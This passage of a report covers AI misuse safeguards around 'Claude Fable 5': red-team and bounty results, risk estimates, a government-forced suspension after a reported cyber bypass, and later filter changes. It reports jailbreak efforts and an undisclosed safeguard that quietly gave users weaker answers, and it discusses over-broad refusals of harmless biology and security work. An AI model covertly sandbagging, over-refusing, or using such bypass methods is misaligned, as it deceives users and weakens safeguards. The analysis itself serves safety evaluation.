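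| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two language models in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then language model | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The drop in compute is the clearest result. At 3.5% of the compute previously needed, a developer can practically check every exchange on every model. The improvement in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% of a year earlier, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, and two of the other designs refused less than the final one.

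The evidence that the final design is also the hardest to break is thin, because it rests on one serious finding in about 1,700 hours of attacks. If the final design were as weak as the one above it in the table, a red team making 198,000 attempts would still find at most one serious attack nearly half the time.

Shadow deployment lets a developer estimate how many harmless requests its safeguards will block before it releases a model, which weakens one argument for early release. The developer runs the new classifier silently on an older model's traffic and has people or another AI system review the requests it would have blocked. Since almost all requests are harmless, the share flagged is itself a good estimate of the false positive rate. The estimate will be less accurate for a much more capable model, because people will bring it harder work, but the developer can still discover before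 launch that a filter blocks most biology requests.

### Fable 5 before launch

In the *System Card* for Fable 5, Anthropic said it expected the cyber safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. To test them, it wrote hacking tasks that its older Opus models could usually complete, so that if an attack on Fable 5 failed, it was probably because of the safeguards rather than the model's lack of skill.

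In an easier test, where nobody tried to evade the safeguards, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts to exploit flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. They took 27 turns on average, which suggests they often react to a pattern of work rather than to the opening request.

The next table shows what happened when outside testers did try to get past the safeguards.

| Tester | Effort | Result |
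|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty, on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for a single task |
| Private bug bounty, on Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days adapting one attack, about five more trying another | One difficult task and several simpler ones completed; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours | None |
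| ALICE | Not stated | No task completed, but uneven blocking of borderline requests |
| Unnamed partner | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | No harmful single request answered |
| UK AI Security Institute | A few hours, then about two days | Single requests answered, then some steps of longer attacks |

In its launch post, Anthropic said that over 1,000 hours of testing in the bounty had produced no universal jailbreak. Testers spent nearly all of those hours attacking Opus 4.8, an older model, behind safeguards similar but not identical to Fable 5's. The outside companies also did most of their work on Opus 4.8. Bounty participants could not automate their attacks at scale or rewind a conversation after a block, and Anthropic lists both limits as reasons for caution.

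The last two rows of the table show how much results depend on the tester. Both groups had the final version of the safeguards. The unnamed partner tried known techniques without success. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, developed its own techniques and got answers to single requests within hours. It then made partial progress on longer attacks but could not reliably complete one. AISI was still working on this when Anthropic released the model. It warned that these were interim results from a short period and should not be used to compare Fable 5's safeguards with those of other models.

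Anthropic's own automated attacker gives a fairer comparison because it used the same method on each model. It had up to 400 turns per task and could go back and try again after being blocked. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. This is good evidence that the new safeguards were much stronger against this kind of attacker, though a company's own attacker may miss the same weaknesses the company does.

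The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, later tested both the launch safeguards and a revised version that Anthropic made after Amazon researchers reported a bypass. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is hard to weigh against AISI's more detailed findings without knowing how many hours CAISI spent or which tasks it attempted. Anthropic wrote on 30 June, three weeks after the launch, that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

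All of these published attacks concerned cybersecurity. The launch post gives no comparable results for the new biology filter, which blocked far more harmless work. Recognising biology is probably easier for a filter than recognising dangerous biology, though attackers can still disguise their questions. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi accepted that a developer facing almost unlimited attempts has to block broadly, but thought that Anthropic had blocked more than it needed to.

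Before launch, Anthropic also estimated from early data that all the safeguards together would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure cannot be compared directly with the 0.05% in the 2026 paper because one session may contain many requests.

### Turning attacker effort into a risk estimate

A result such as "five days of expert work" does not by itself show whether a model is safe enough to release, but developers can use a safety case to connect the two. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), following the UK Ministry of Defence, defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The simplest safety case for an AI model is that it lacks the ability to do serious harm. Once a model has that ability, the developer has to argue that its safeguards keep the risk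 low enough.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through such an argument for an imaginary developer. Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team then tries to get them answered, and the developer records how many answers each member has obtained after a given amount of time. Members who would have lost their accounts may continue, but the developer adds the time it would take them to get a new account.

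The developer then estimates the yearly harm:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the number of people who attempt an attack each year, and D is the damage if an attack succeeds. The function f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to work, and p(t) is the chance of success after working for time t. The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers. Safeguards lower it by making each stage take longer, so more people give up. The developer calculates R with and without the model, and the difference is the risk the model adds.

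Suppose that four people a year are willing to spend the three months an attack takes. Each has a 0.5% chance of success without the model and a 5% chance with an unguarded model, so the expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.02 to 0.2 a year. Now suppose that getting past the safeguards takes three more months, and only one of the four is willing to work that long. That person still has a 5% chance and the other three have a 0.5% chance each, so the expected number is 0.065 a year. The guarded model therefore adds 0.045 successful attacks a year, while the unguarded model would add 0.18.

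If two of the four would keep trying for six months, the guarded model adds 0.09 attacks a year, twice as many. A red team can measure how long it takes to get past a classifier, but not how long real attackers would keep trying. Experts have to estimate that, along with the number of attackers and the damage. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with very uncertain inputs. Cautious guesses at every step only partly solve this, because a developer that always assumes the worst will restrict models that are safe.

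Response time matters because safeguards may suddenly stop working after launch. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that removes all protection at once. In their example, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable limit because attackers still needed time to carry out their plans. A developer that can repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month would therefore act in time. It has to keep its red team working after release, watch for jailbreaks on social media and black markets, and act before the estimated risk reaches the limit.

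Similarly, Anthropic wants any remaining jailbreaks for Fable 5 to be so slow and costly that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. For the most severe ones, it has promised to begin deploying a first fix as soon as it confirms the problem.

The example is a poor fit for some of the dangers that led Anthropic to block so much. Clymer and colleagues assume that an attack takes at least two weeks and many requests. They acknowledge that the argument is hard to make when a few requests are enough, and that a developer probably could not react in time to harm that unfolds quickly. Some cyberattacks unfold that quickly. They also assume that attackers have little expertise and less than $30,000, so the red team can outperform them. Anthropic's broad biology filter is meant partly for well-resourced groups, which may have more time and more skilled people than the red team.

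### What the tests cannot rule out

Testers can fail to find a bypass that exists, as the 2026 paper shows. In the bounty for the design with two language models in sequence, no single jailbreak got the system to answer all the questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. But Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. The Fable 5 bounty did not allow highly automated attacks, although AISI and Trajectory Labs went beyond manual prompting in their own tests.

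AISI's wider testing has had similar results. In December 2025 the UK government reported, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that every system the institute had tested could still be bypassed in some way. Safeguards were improving, however. Computer Weekly reported from the same study that the time AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours across model generations. In its review of 2025, AISI reported finding dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, in biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Trajectory Labs spent about five days trying to use it against Fable 5's safeguards and got only partial results.

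A run of failed attempts can also only put an upper limit on the success rate. If n independent attempts all fail, the rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. That limit is about 1 in 670 for the 2,000 submissions in the private bounty, and about 1 in 33,000 for the 100,000 public attempts, none of which produced a universal jailbreak. If users of a popular model made ten million similar attempts, as many as 300 could succeed at the lower rate.

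Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that attackers are interchangeable. Success may depend on a few unusually skilled people, and a bounty may not attract any of them. Someone who can sell a jailbreak to criminals, or who works for a hostile government, has little reason to report it for $15,000. Sharma and colleagues acknowledged that their volunteers represented only some of the possible attackers and that larger rewards might have produced stronger attacks.

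The tests were also short. Outside experts spent hours or days on Fable 5's safeguards, whereas a determined group could work for months and spread its requests over many accounts. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 for 30 days to catch attacks that extend over many requests, but a patient attacker could take longer. Clymer and colleagues recommend giving red teams months too, which requires a developer to either delay the launch or continue the tests after it.

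Finally, the results apply only to the version the testers attacked. When a developer narrows a filter, as Anthropic later did by retraining its biology classifier, requests it used to block start to reach the model. An attack that failed against the old version may work against the new one, so the red team has to test again each time the developer narrows the filter as promised.

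## The release, suspension and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak when it released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government forced the model offline over a much smaller bypass. It came back on 1 July with a stricter filter.

### From selected partners to everyone

In April, Anthropic had decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic first gave the model to 12 US technology and financial companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, so they could fix flaws in their own software before attackers found them. About 40 more US software companies followed, in consultation with US security agencies. By June, about 200 organisations had access, according to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*.

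Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to offer such abilities to all its users once its safeguards were strong enough. In the month before the launch, it moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on the safeguards. About a week before releasing Fable 5, it predicted that other companies could release equally capable models with fewer protections within six to twelve months. If that was right, holding Fable 5 back would have kept such abilities from attackers for a year at most, though a year would have given people a lot of time to repair software.

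Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Requests about cybersecurity, and most requests about biology and chemistry, went to the older Claude Opus 4.8. So did requests that looked like distillation, which means training a rival model on Fable 5's answers. Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough.

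### Complaints in the first days

Security researchers complained almost immediately. Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM X-Force, wrote that Fable 5 rejected anything even tangentially related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, a cybersecurity veteran, told TechCrunch that asking the model to "write secure code" was enough to trigger the safeguards. SC Media reported both complaints. Suiche's example is awkward for Anthropic because defenders want every programmer to write secure code.

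The biology filter was at least as easy to trigger. The day after the launch, the journalist Timothy B. Lee asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was switched to the older model. By the time Lee described this in Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the same question got a normal answer. Anthropic can correct some mistakes this quickly because no plausible answer to the flagged question would help anyone build a weapon, but virology questions are much harder to clear.

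Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" and hoped that Anthropic could tune them over time, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Karpathy was not an independent observer, since he had joined Anthropic a month earlier.

Such stories can't show how often the filters blocked harmless work, since people post about surprising refusals and not ordinary answers. They are also poor evidence that the filters stopped attackers, and the red-team results are much better. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its safeguards were so strong that many users had complained about their breadth. But a filter triggered by the word "protein" may be reacting to vocabulary, which a careful attacker can avoid.

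### What "less than 5% of sessions" can hide

Anthropic told users at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That is reassuring for an accountant but means very little for a biologist, because the safeguards could block nearly every session in a small profession while the overall average stayed low. The numbers below are invented.

| Users | Sessions per week | Sessions with a fallback | Share |
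|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists | 5,000 | 4,500 | 90% |
| Security professionals | 10,000 | 8,000 | 80% |
| Everyone else | 985,000 | 19,700 | 2% |
| All users | 1,000,000 | 32,200 | 3.2% |

The developer in this example can truthfully say that "less than 5%" of sessions fall back to a weaker model, even though nine in ten of the biologists' sessions do. If the remaining biology sessions fell back too, the overall figure would rise by only 0.05 percentage points.

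The average can also improve while biologists gain nothing. If the developer halves the rate for everyone else, the average drops from 3.2% to 2.2%. If biologists give up on the model and run 4,000 fewer sessions a week, the average falls to 2.9%, and the developer appears to have made progress when it has only lost users it was blocking.

A session is also a crude unit, because a fallback in the middle of a day-long programming task counts the same as one in a two-line chat. To show that it is keeping its promise to narrow a filter, a developer should publish the fallback rate for each affected field and the number of people in that field who still use the model.

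### The hidden safeguard

The angriest reaction was to a safeguard that Anthropic expected to affect only about 0.03% of traffic. The 319-page *System Card* disclosed that Fable 5 would deliberately give weaker answers, without notifying users, when it detected requests about developing frontier AI models, such as building training infrastructure. According to Goldman, Anthropic defended the measure as a way to avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms of use. Lee took these developers to be rivals, especially those in China.

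Anthropic had hidden the safeguard so that it could be narrower and ready sooner. It affected fewer harmless requests than any of Fable 5's other new safeguards, but it was also the one people hated most.

Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that it would hold back people using AI to fight cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

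A hidden block also harms users whose requests it doesn't affect. Suppose a university group asks Fable 5 to help improve a training method and gets a poor answer. The group can't tell whether the idea is bad, the model is weak or the safeguard has interfered. Everyone doing similar work has the same doubt about every answer, including the good ones. In the earlier formula, c is therefore much larger for a hidden block than for a visible fallback, where the user at least knows to look elsewhere.

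Anthropic gave way and apologised late on 10 June, a day after the launch. It said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as those in cybersecurity and biology did. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Anthropic's first change to Fable 5's safeguards therefore made one of them more transparent and perhaps broader.

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the visible notice but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering others, and making the block visible did not address this.

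### Amazon's report and the export controls

In the same week, researchers at Amazon tested Fable 5 and found a way to get past its cyber safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, reported this to Anthropic.

According to Herrera and Nolan, the White House learned of the finding almost by accident, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with officials about something else on Thursday 11 June. The officials encouraged Jassy to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos. Jassy did so the same day, but also told Bessent that the cyber abilities of all frontier models were a concern, including those from other companies.

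On Friday, the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes. At 5:21pm Eastern Time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a government licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. US export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees too.

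The order did not prohibit Americans from using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that access ended at about 10pm, less than five hours after the letter arrived. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models, according to a Reuters report published in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, but the company believed it was about the Amazon bypass.

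### The two sides' accounts

The government objected partly to Anthropic's attitude. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Other officials called the controls a last resort after hours of asking for cooperation. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, the government had also made clear that Fable 5 would be the first test case for a new executive order, signed on 2 June, that set up voluntary cooperation between AI developers and the government.

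A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. Axios's *They screwed us* (2026) reported that Anthropic also said the government had explicitly approved the release. Most of these claims come from unnamed people aligned with one side of the dispute. The claims may conflict less than they seem to, because Amodei argued that the bypass was too narrow to justify a withdrawal, and officials who wanted an immediate fix could easily have taken that as a refusal.

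The evidence about the bypass itself is better. Anthropic later repeated the Amazon tests on other models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, and other people had access to them. If the finding is right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't already get, and H, the expected harm from a missed request, was close to zero for these requests.

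However, officials were reasonably worried about what someone might reach next, beyond what Anthropic had measured the bypass reaching. An administration official said that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because they did not exceed Mythos's level of ability. A small hole in the safeguards of a model that capable is more worrying than the same hole in a weaker one. According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards within days, foreign adversaries could too. A White House official also said that the National Security Agency (NSA) had verified Amazon's findings, according to We Got This Covered, which was retelling a Politico report.

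The UK AI Security Institute's partial success before launch gives this worry some support. But a working bypass does not necessarily lead to anything dangerous, and the government published no evidence that this one did. Officials reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass. No developer knows how to build those, so applying this standard consistently would stop every new frontier model, as Anthropic pointed out.

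The bypass may also have been the last of several grievances. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had fallen out with the Pentagon by refusing to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The government then approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, and Anthropic later added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China, and that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

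Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported, citing an unnamed source, that officials also suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this with the company. If this suspicion drove the decision, the suspension is weaker evidence of how a government would respond to a similar bypass in another company's model.

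### Criticism from outside

About 100 cybersecurity professionals signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) lists Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, and Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, among the signatories. They argued that the government had taken the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it. Fable 5's public version already sent most cyber work to Opus 4.8, so losing it hurt defenders less than the letter suggests. The loss of Mythos 5 was more serious because Anthropic's vetted partners used it for that work.

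Lawyers mainly objected to the powers the government had used. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the Commerce Department had long held that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code, is not an export. The department had said so in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014. Members of Congress had also proposed a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if it already had that power. The firm saw a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, given the models' reported abilities, but knew of no precedent for using that concern to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

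Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* adds that the Commerce Department regularly sends private letters of this kind to semiconductor makers, usually about specific customers. It was unclear why the department had singled out Anthropic, and because of the secrecy, other developers had to guess what would trigger the same treatment. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

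On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions, listed in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) from Rep. Liccardo's office. They asked whether other public models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem, and what criteria would be used to determine when access could return. If the system for withdrawing models had been predictable, officials would have answered these questions before using it.

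Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. This matters particularly for early release, which depends on people finding weaknesses and reporting them quickly. If reporting a minor bypass can lead to a product being pulled from the market, a developer has a reason to keep quiet about the next one.

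### The return with a stricter filter

Senior technical staff from Anthropic travelled to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. On 26 June, the government let some US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. Although Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than the heavily guarded Fable 5, it came back first because the government trusted the people who would be using it. The same day, another AI developer released its new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request.

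On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocked the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic wrote that in the remaining cases, the model might give information too vague to help an attacker. The company acknowledged that the new classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often.

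The 99% figure applies to a single known technique and does not measure how well the classifier would stop an attacker who finds a different one. The false positives affected programmers the most, and programmers far outnumber professional hackers or virologists.

By Anthropic's own account, the extra blocking also achieved little directly. Anthropic sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which it had just found could identify the same vulnerabilities, so users blocked by Fable 5 could probably still get much the same help. The new classifier may still have prevented more serious misuse, and it helped restore access to the model's other capabilities. For Anthropic and its customers, restoring that access was probably worth many needless blocks.

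The first major change to the cyber safeguards after launch therefore made them broader, three weeks after Anthropic had promised to narrow them. Anthropic repeated the promise when it introduced the new classifier, and narrower filters followed from August. But the outside pressure had all been for broader safeguards. The government could see a bypass and demand that Anthropic close it, while no agency was responsible for programmers whose debugging requests went to an older model.

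Anthropic also agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and to report malicious activity, according to the German broadcaster DW. It promised government testers earlier access to models and safeguards, and set up a team to watch around the clock for jailbreak reports. It also began working with other companies to draft a common scale for jailbreak severity. Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters reported.

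### How much the withdrawal proves

The case for early release relies partly on the developer being able to reverse it. Fable 5 shows that reversal is technically easy for a model that runs on servers the company controls. Anthropic removed the model within five hours of receiving the order and restored it 19 days later with a different classifier.

The withdrawal does not show whether a company would decide on its own that its safeguards had failed and take a popular model offline while it was preparing to sell shares to the public and rivals were ready to take its customers. An outside power made the decision, under a law that may not allow it and without published criteria. Anthropic opposed the withdrawal before and after it happened and called it a misunderstanding, and it may well have been right about the bypass.

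The suspension also did not test how well withdrawal works during an attack. Anthropic said on 12 June that nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to a harmful result. If someone had already used Fable 5 to break into a hospital's network, five hours might have been too long. Withdrawal also caused problems for users. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 when it disappeared.

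The bypass came to light within three days of the launch, but the people who found it worked for Amazon, which had been among the first companies with access to Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic could perhaps have learned about the bypass by asking them to attack Fable 5's safeguards before it released the model to everyone else. The quick discovery therefore may not support the argument that developers learn about missed attacks faster once the public has a model.

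## How AI safeguards have changed after release

Anthropic's first big change to Fable 5's cyber filter made it stricter, but the company then narrowed its filters in August, September and November 2026, reporting a large drop in blocks each time. Fewer blocks are an improvement only if the filters still stop dangerous requests, and Anthropic published much less about whether they did.

### The record since May 2025

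The table lists 17 changes at four developers. "Tightened" covers both new and stricter safeguards, including those introduced with a new model.

| Date | Change | Direction | What prompted it | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic puts weapons filters on Claude Opus 4 | Tightened | It could not rule out dangerous ability | Blocks on a narrow set of topics |
| July 2025 | OpenAI applies "High" biology safeguards to ChatGPT agent | Tightened | It could not rule out dangerous ability | Automatic checks on biology content |
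| August 2025 | Google adds protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Tightened | An early-warning result on weapons knowledge | More refusals of harmless requests than Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| September 2025 | Anthropic refines its weapons filters | Relaxed | Needless blocks | Half as many false positives as in May |
| January 2026 | xAI restricts Grok's editing of photos of real people | Tightened | Outcry over sexualised images | Limits for free and paying users |
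| February 2026 | OpenAI first applies "High" cyber safeguards | Tightened | Greater hacking ability | Stronger checks at each later launch |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 behind broad filters | Tightened | Greater cyber and biology ability | Fallbacks in under 5% of sessions |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic requires 30-day data retention for Fable 5 | Tightened | Attacks spread over many sessions | No zero-retention option for businesses |
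| 10 June 2026 | Anthropic makes a hidden safeguard visible | Mixed | Users' anger | Possibly more false positives |
| 12 June 2026 | Anthropic withdraws Fable 5 | Tightened | US export controls | No access for 19 days |
| 1 July 2026 | Anthropic restores Fable 5 with a stricter cyber filter | Mixed | Amazon's report and government pressure | Over 99% of attempts with one technique blocked |
| 7 August 2026 | Anthropic retrains Fable 5's biology filter | Relaxed | Needless blocks | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
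| 10 August 2026 | OpenAI offers vetted defenders a less restricted model | Relaxed | Defenders' high refusal rates | Fewer refusals of dual-use cyber requests |
| 1 September 2026 | Anthropic allows searches for flaws in source code on Fable 5.1 | Relaxed | Needless blocks on defensive work | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per Claude Code session |
| 1 September 2026 | Anthropic waives data retention for eligible customers | Removed for some | Business customers' objections | Zero retention until a replacement is ready |
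| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra with stronger cyber safeguards | Tightened | First "Critical" cyber rating | 91.5% of jailbreak tests refused, up from 59% |
| 9 November 2026 | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 with narrower blocking | Relaxed | Needless blocks | About 55% fewer blocks in early tests |

Developers tightened safeguards in nine cases, relaxed them in five, removed one for some customers, and made mixed changes in two. Seven of the nine cases of tightening came with a new product. The other two, xAI's image limits and the withdrawal of Fable 5, came after release and under outside pressure, as did the stricter filter in July. Nobody ordered developers to relax safeguards, though customers had asked for several of the relaxations.

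These 17 rows are a selective sample, so the counts can't be used to estimate how likely a broad safeguard is to become narrower. Eleven rows concern Anthropic, which has been unusually open about its filters, and only one each concerns Google and xAI. Developers also adjust classifiers without announcing it, as Anthropic apparently did when Fable 5 began answering "What is protein?" within days. Companies have much more reason to publicize a reduction in blocking than an increase.

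### The first weapons filters

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with added filters against weapons misuse, a step it described as provisional. It had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need this stronger protection, but it could no longer rule that out. The filters covered only a narrow set of questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

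Anthropic narrowed its filters within months. When it launched Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported half as many false positives as in May and a tenth as many as when it first described the method. Users could also continue a blocked conversation with an older model, an early form of fallback. Nine months later, Anthropic blocked almost all biology on Fable 5. Even after a filter becomes more precise on one model, the next model's filter may be less precise, because a more capable model may bring dangers that the developer hasn't yet learned to recognise.

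OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks. The company had no firm evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards for a "High" rating. Google added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think the next month and acknowledged that the model refused harmless requests more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

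xAI's image limits came about in the opposite way. Its chatbot Grok let people edit photographs of real people, and around New Year 2026 users made large numbers of sexualised images of women, and some of children. xAI first restricted the image tools to paying customers, then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. The company had released a product with narrow safeguards and tightened them once the harm became public. That can work, at a cost to the victims, when everyone can see the harm. A person who gets help with a pathogen leaves no such public trail.

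### Three ways to block less

A developer can block fewer requests by building a classifier that separates harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately. It can also keep the same classifier and raise the threshold, so that the classifier blocks only on stronger evidence, or it can shorten the list of forbidden tasks.

Suppose a cyber filter blocks 1,000 requests a day. Of these, 20 come from attackers who want a working exploit, 400 from people looking for flaws in software, and 580 are ordinary programming requests. Suppose also that each method reduces the number of blocked requests by 40%.

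| | Exploit requests blocked | Flaw searches blocked | Ordinary requests blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 20 | 400 | 580 | 1,000 |
| Better classifier | 20 | 400 | 180 | 600 |
| Higher threshold | 16 | 284 | 300 | 600 |
| Shorter list | 20 | 0 | 580 | 600 |

The developer could truthfully announce "40% fewer blocks" in all three cases. But with the higher threshold, four more exploit requests get through each day. With the shorter list, 400 flaw searches get through, and some may come from attackers. These searches don't count as misses because the developer now permits them, so a test of recall would show no change. Only the better classifier reduces needless blocks without letting anything else through.

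### The August biology update

Anthropic's August update mainly improved the classifier. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the list of permitted and forbidden content to describe harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then produced new training data from the list and retrained the classifier. After the update, Fable 5 could help far more often with lab results, symptoms, biology lessons and clinical work.

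Anthropic kept dual-use research on the forbidden list but shrank the safety margin around it. Its diagram of the change shows the boundary moving closer to the dual-use material. The margin exists to absorb the classifier's mistakes near the boundary, so a developer can reasonably shrink it when the classifier makes fewer of them. Judging whether Anthropic moved the boundary too far would require knowing the classifier's recall before and after the change.

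Anthropic gave no such figure. It said only that it had verified the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. Suppose the update spares users 85,000 needless blocks, each costing 10 cents because a less capable model answers instead. The gain is $8,500, and a single additional missed request would outweigh it if the expected harm from that request exceeded $8,500. For a filter meant to prevent biological weapons, even a small fall in recall could outweigh the benefit.

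The launch version blocked almost all biology questions, so an 85% cut in blocking suggests that roughly one in seven still went to the less capable model, if people kept asking the same kinds of question. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quoted one observer's joke that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Users had also reported that harmless requests stopped some sessions partway through a task.

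The update is weak evidence that a developer needs a public release to improve its filter. Complaints probably helped Anthropic see which harmless uses mattered most. But it could have rewritten the list, consulted experts and retrained the classifier before launch, and it could have tested the result in a shadow deployment. Early release also gave other users the model while this work went on, which was probably a larger benefit than the help with improving the filter.

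### The September cyber update

When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, it made several changes, including letting everyone use the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the text that programmers write. It continued to block the same search in compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that customers usually receive. Anthropic reasoned that defenders tend to have the source code, while attackers often have only the binary. This distinction is less useful for open-source software because attackers can read the source code too.

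Anthropic also reported that the classifier now made fewer mistakes on defensive work, such as writing secure code and fixing known flaws. To check this, the company took cyber-related traffic from two older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5 did. It blocked more than Opus 5 did, partly because Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1, since the new model was better at hacking.

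The reduction of about 60% in cyber interventions therefore comes from a shorter list and a better classifier, partly offset by a wider margin. Anthropic did not publish how much each contributed. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* described the reduction as one that "some users could see", so it may not apply to everyone.

The new rule makes the June suspension look odd. If Amazon's researchers were working from source code, Fable 5.1 would have given them most of the same results in September without any bypass. Anthropic's new policy also allows the model, in some cases, to write inputs that demonstrate a flaw, but not a working exploit.

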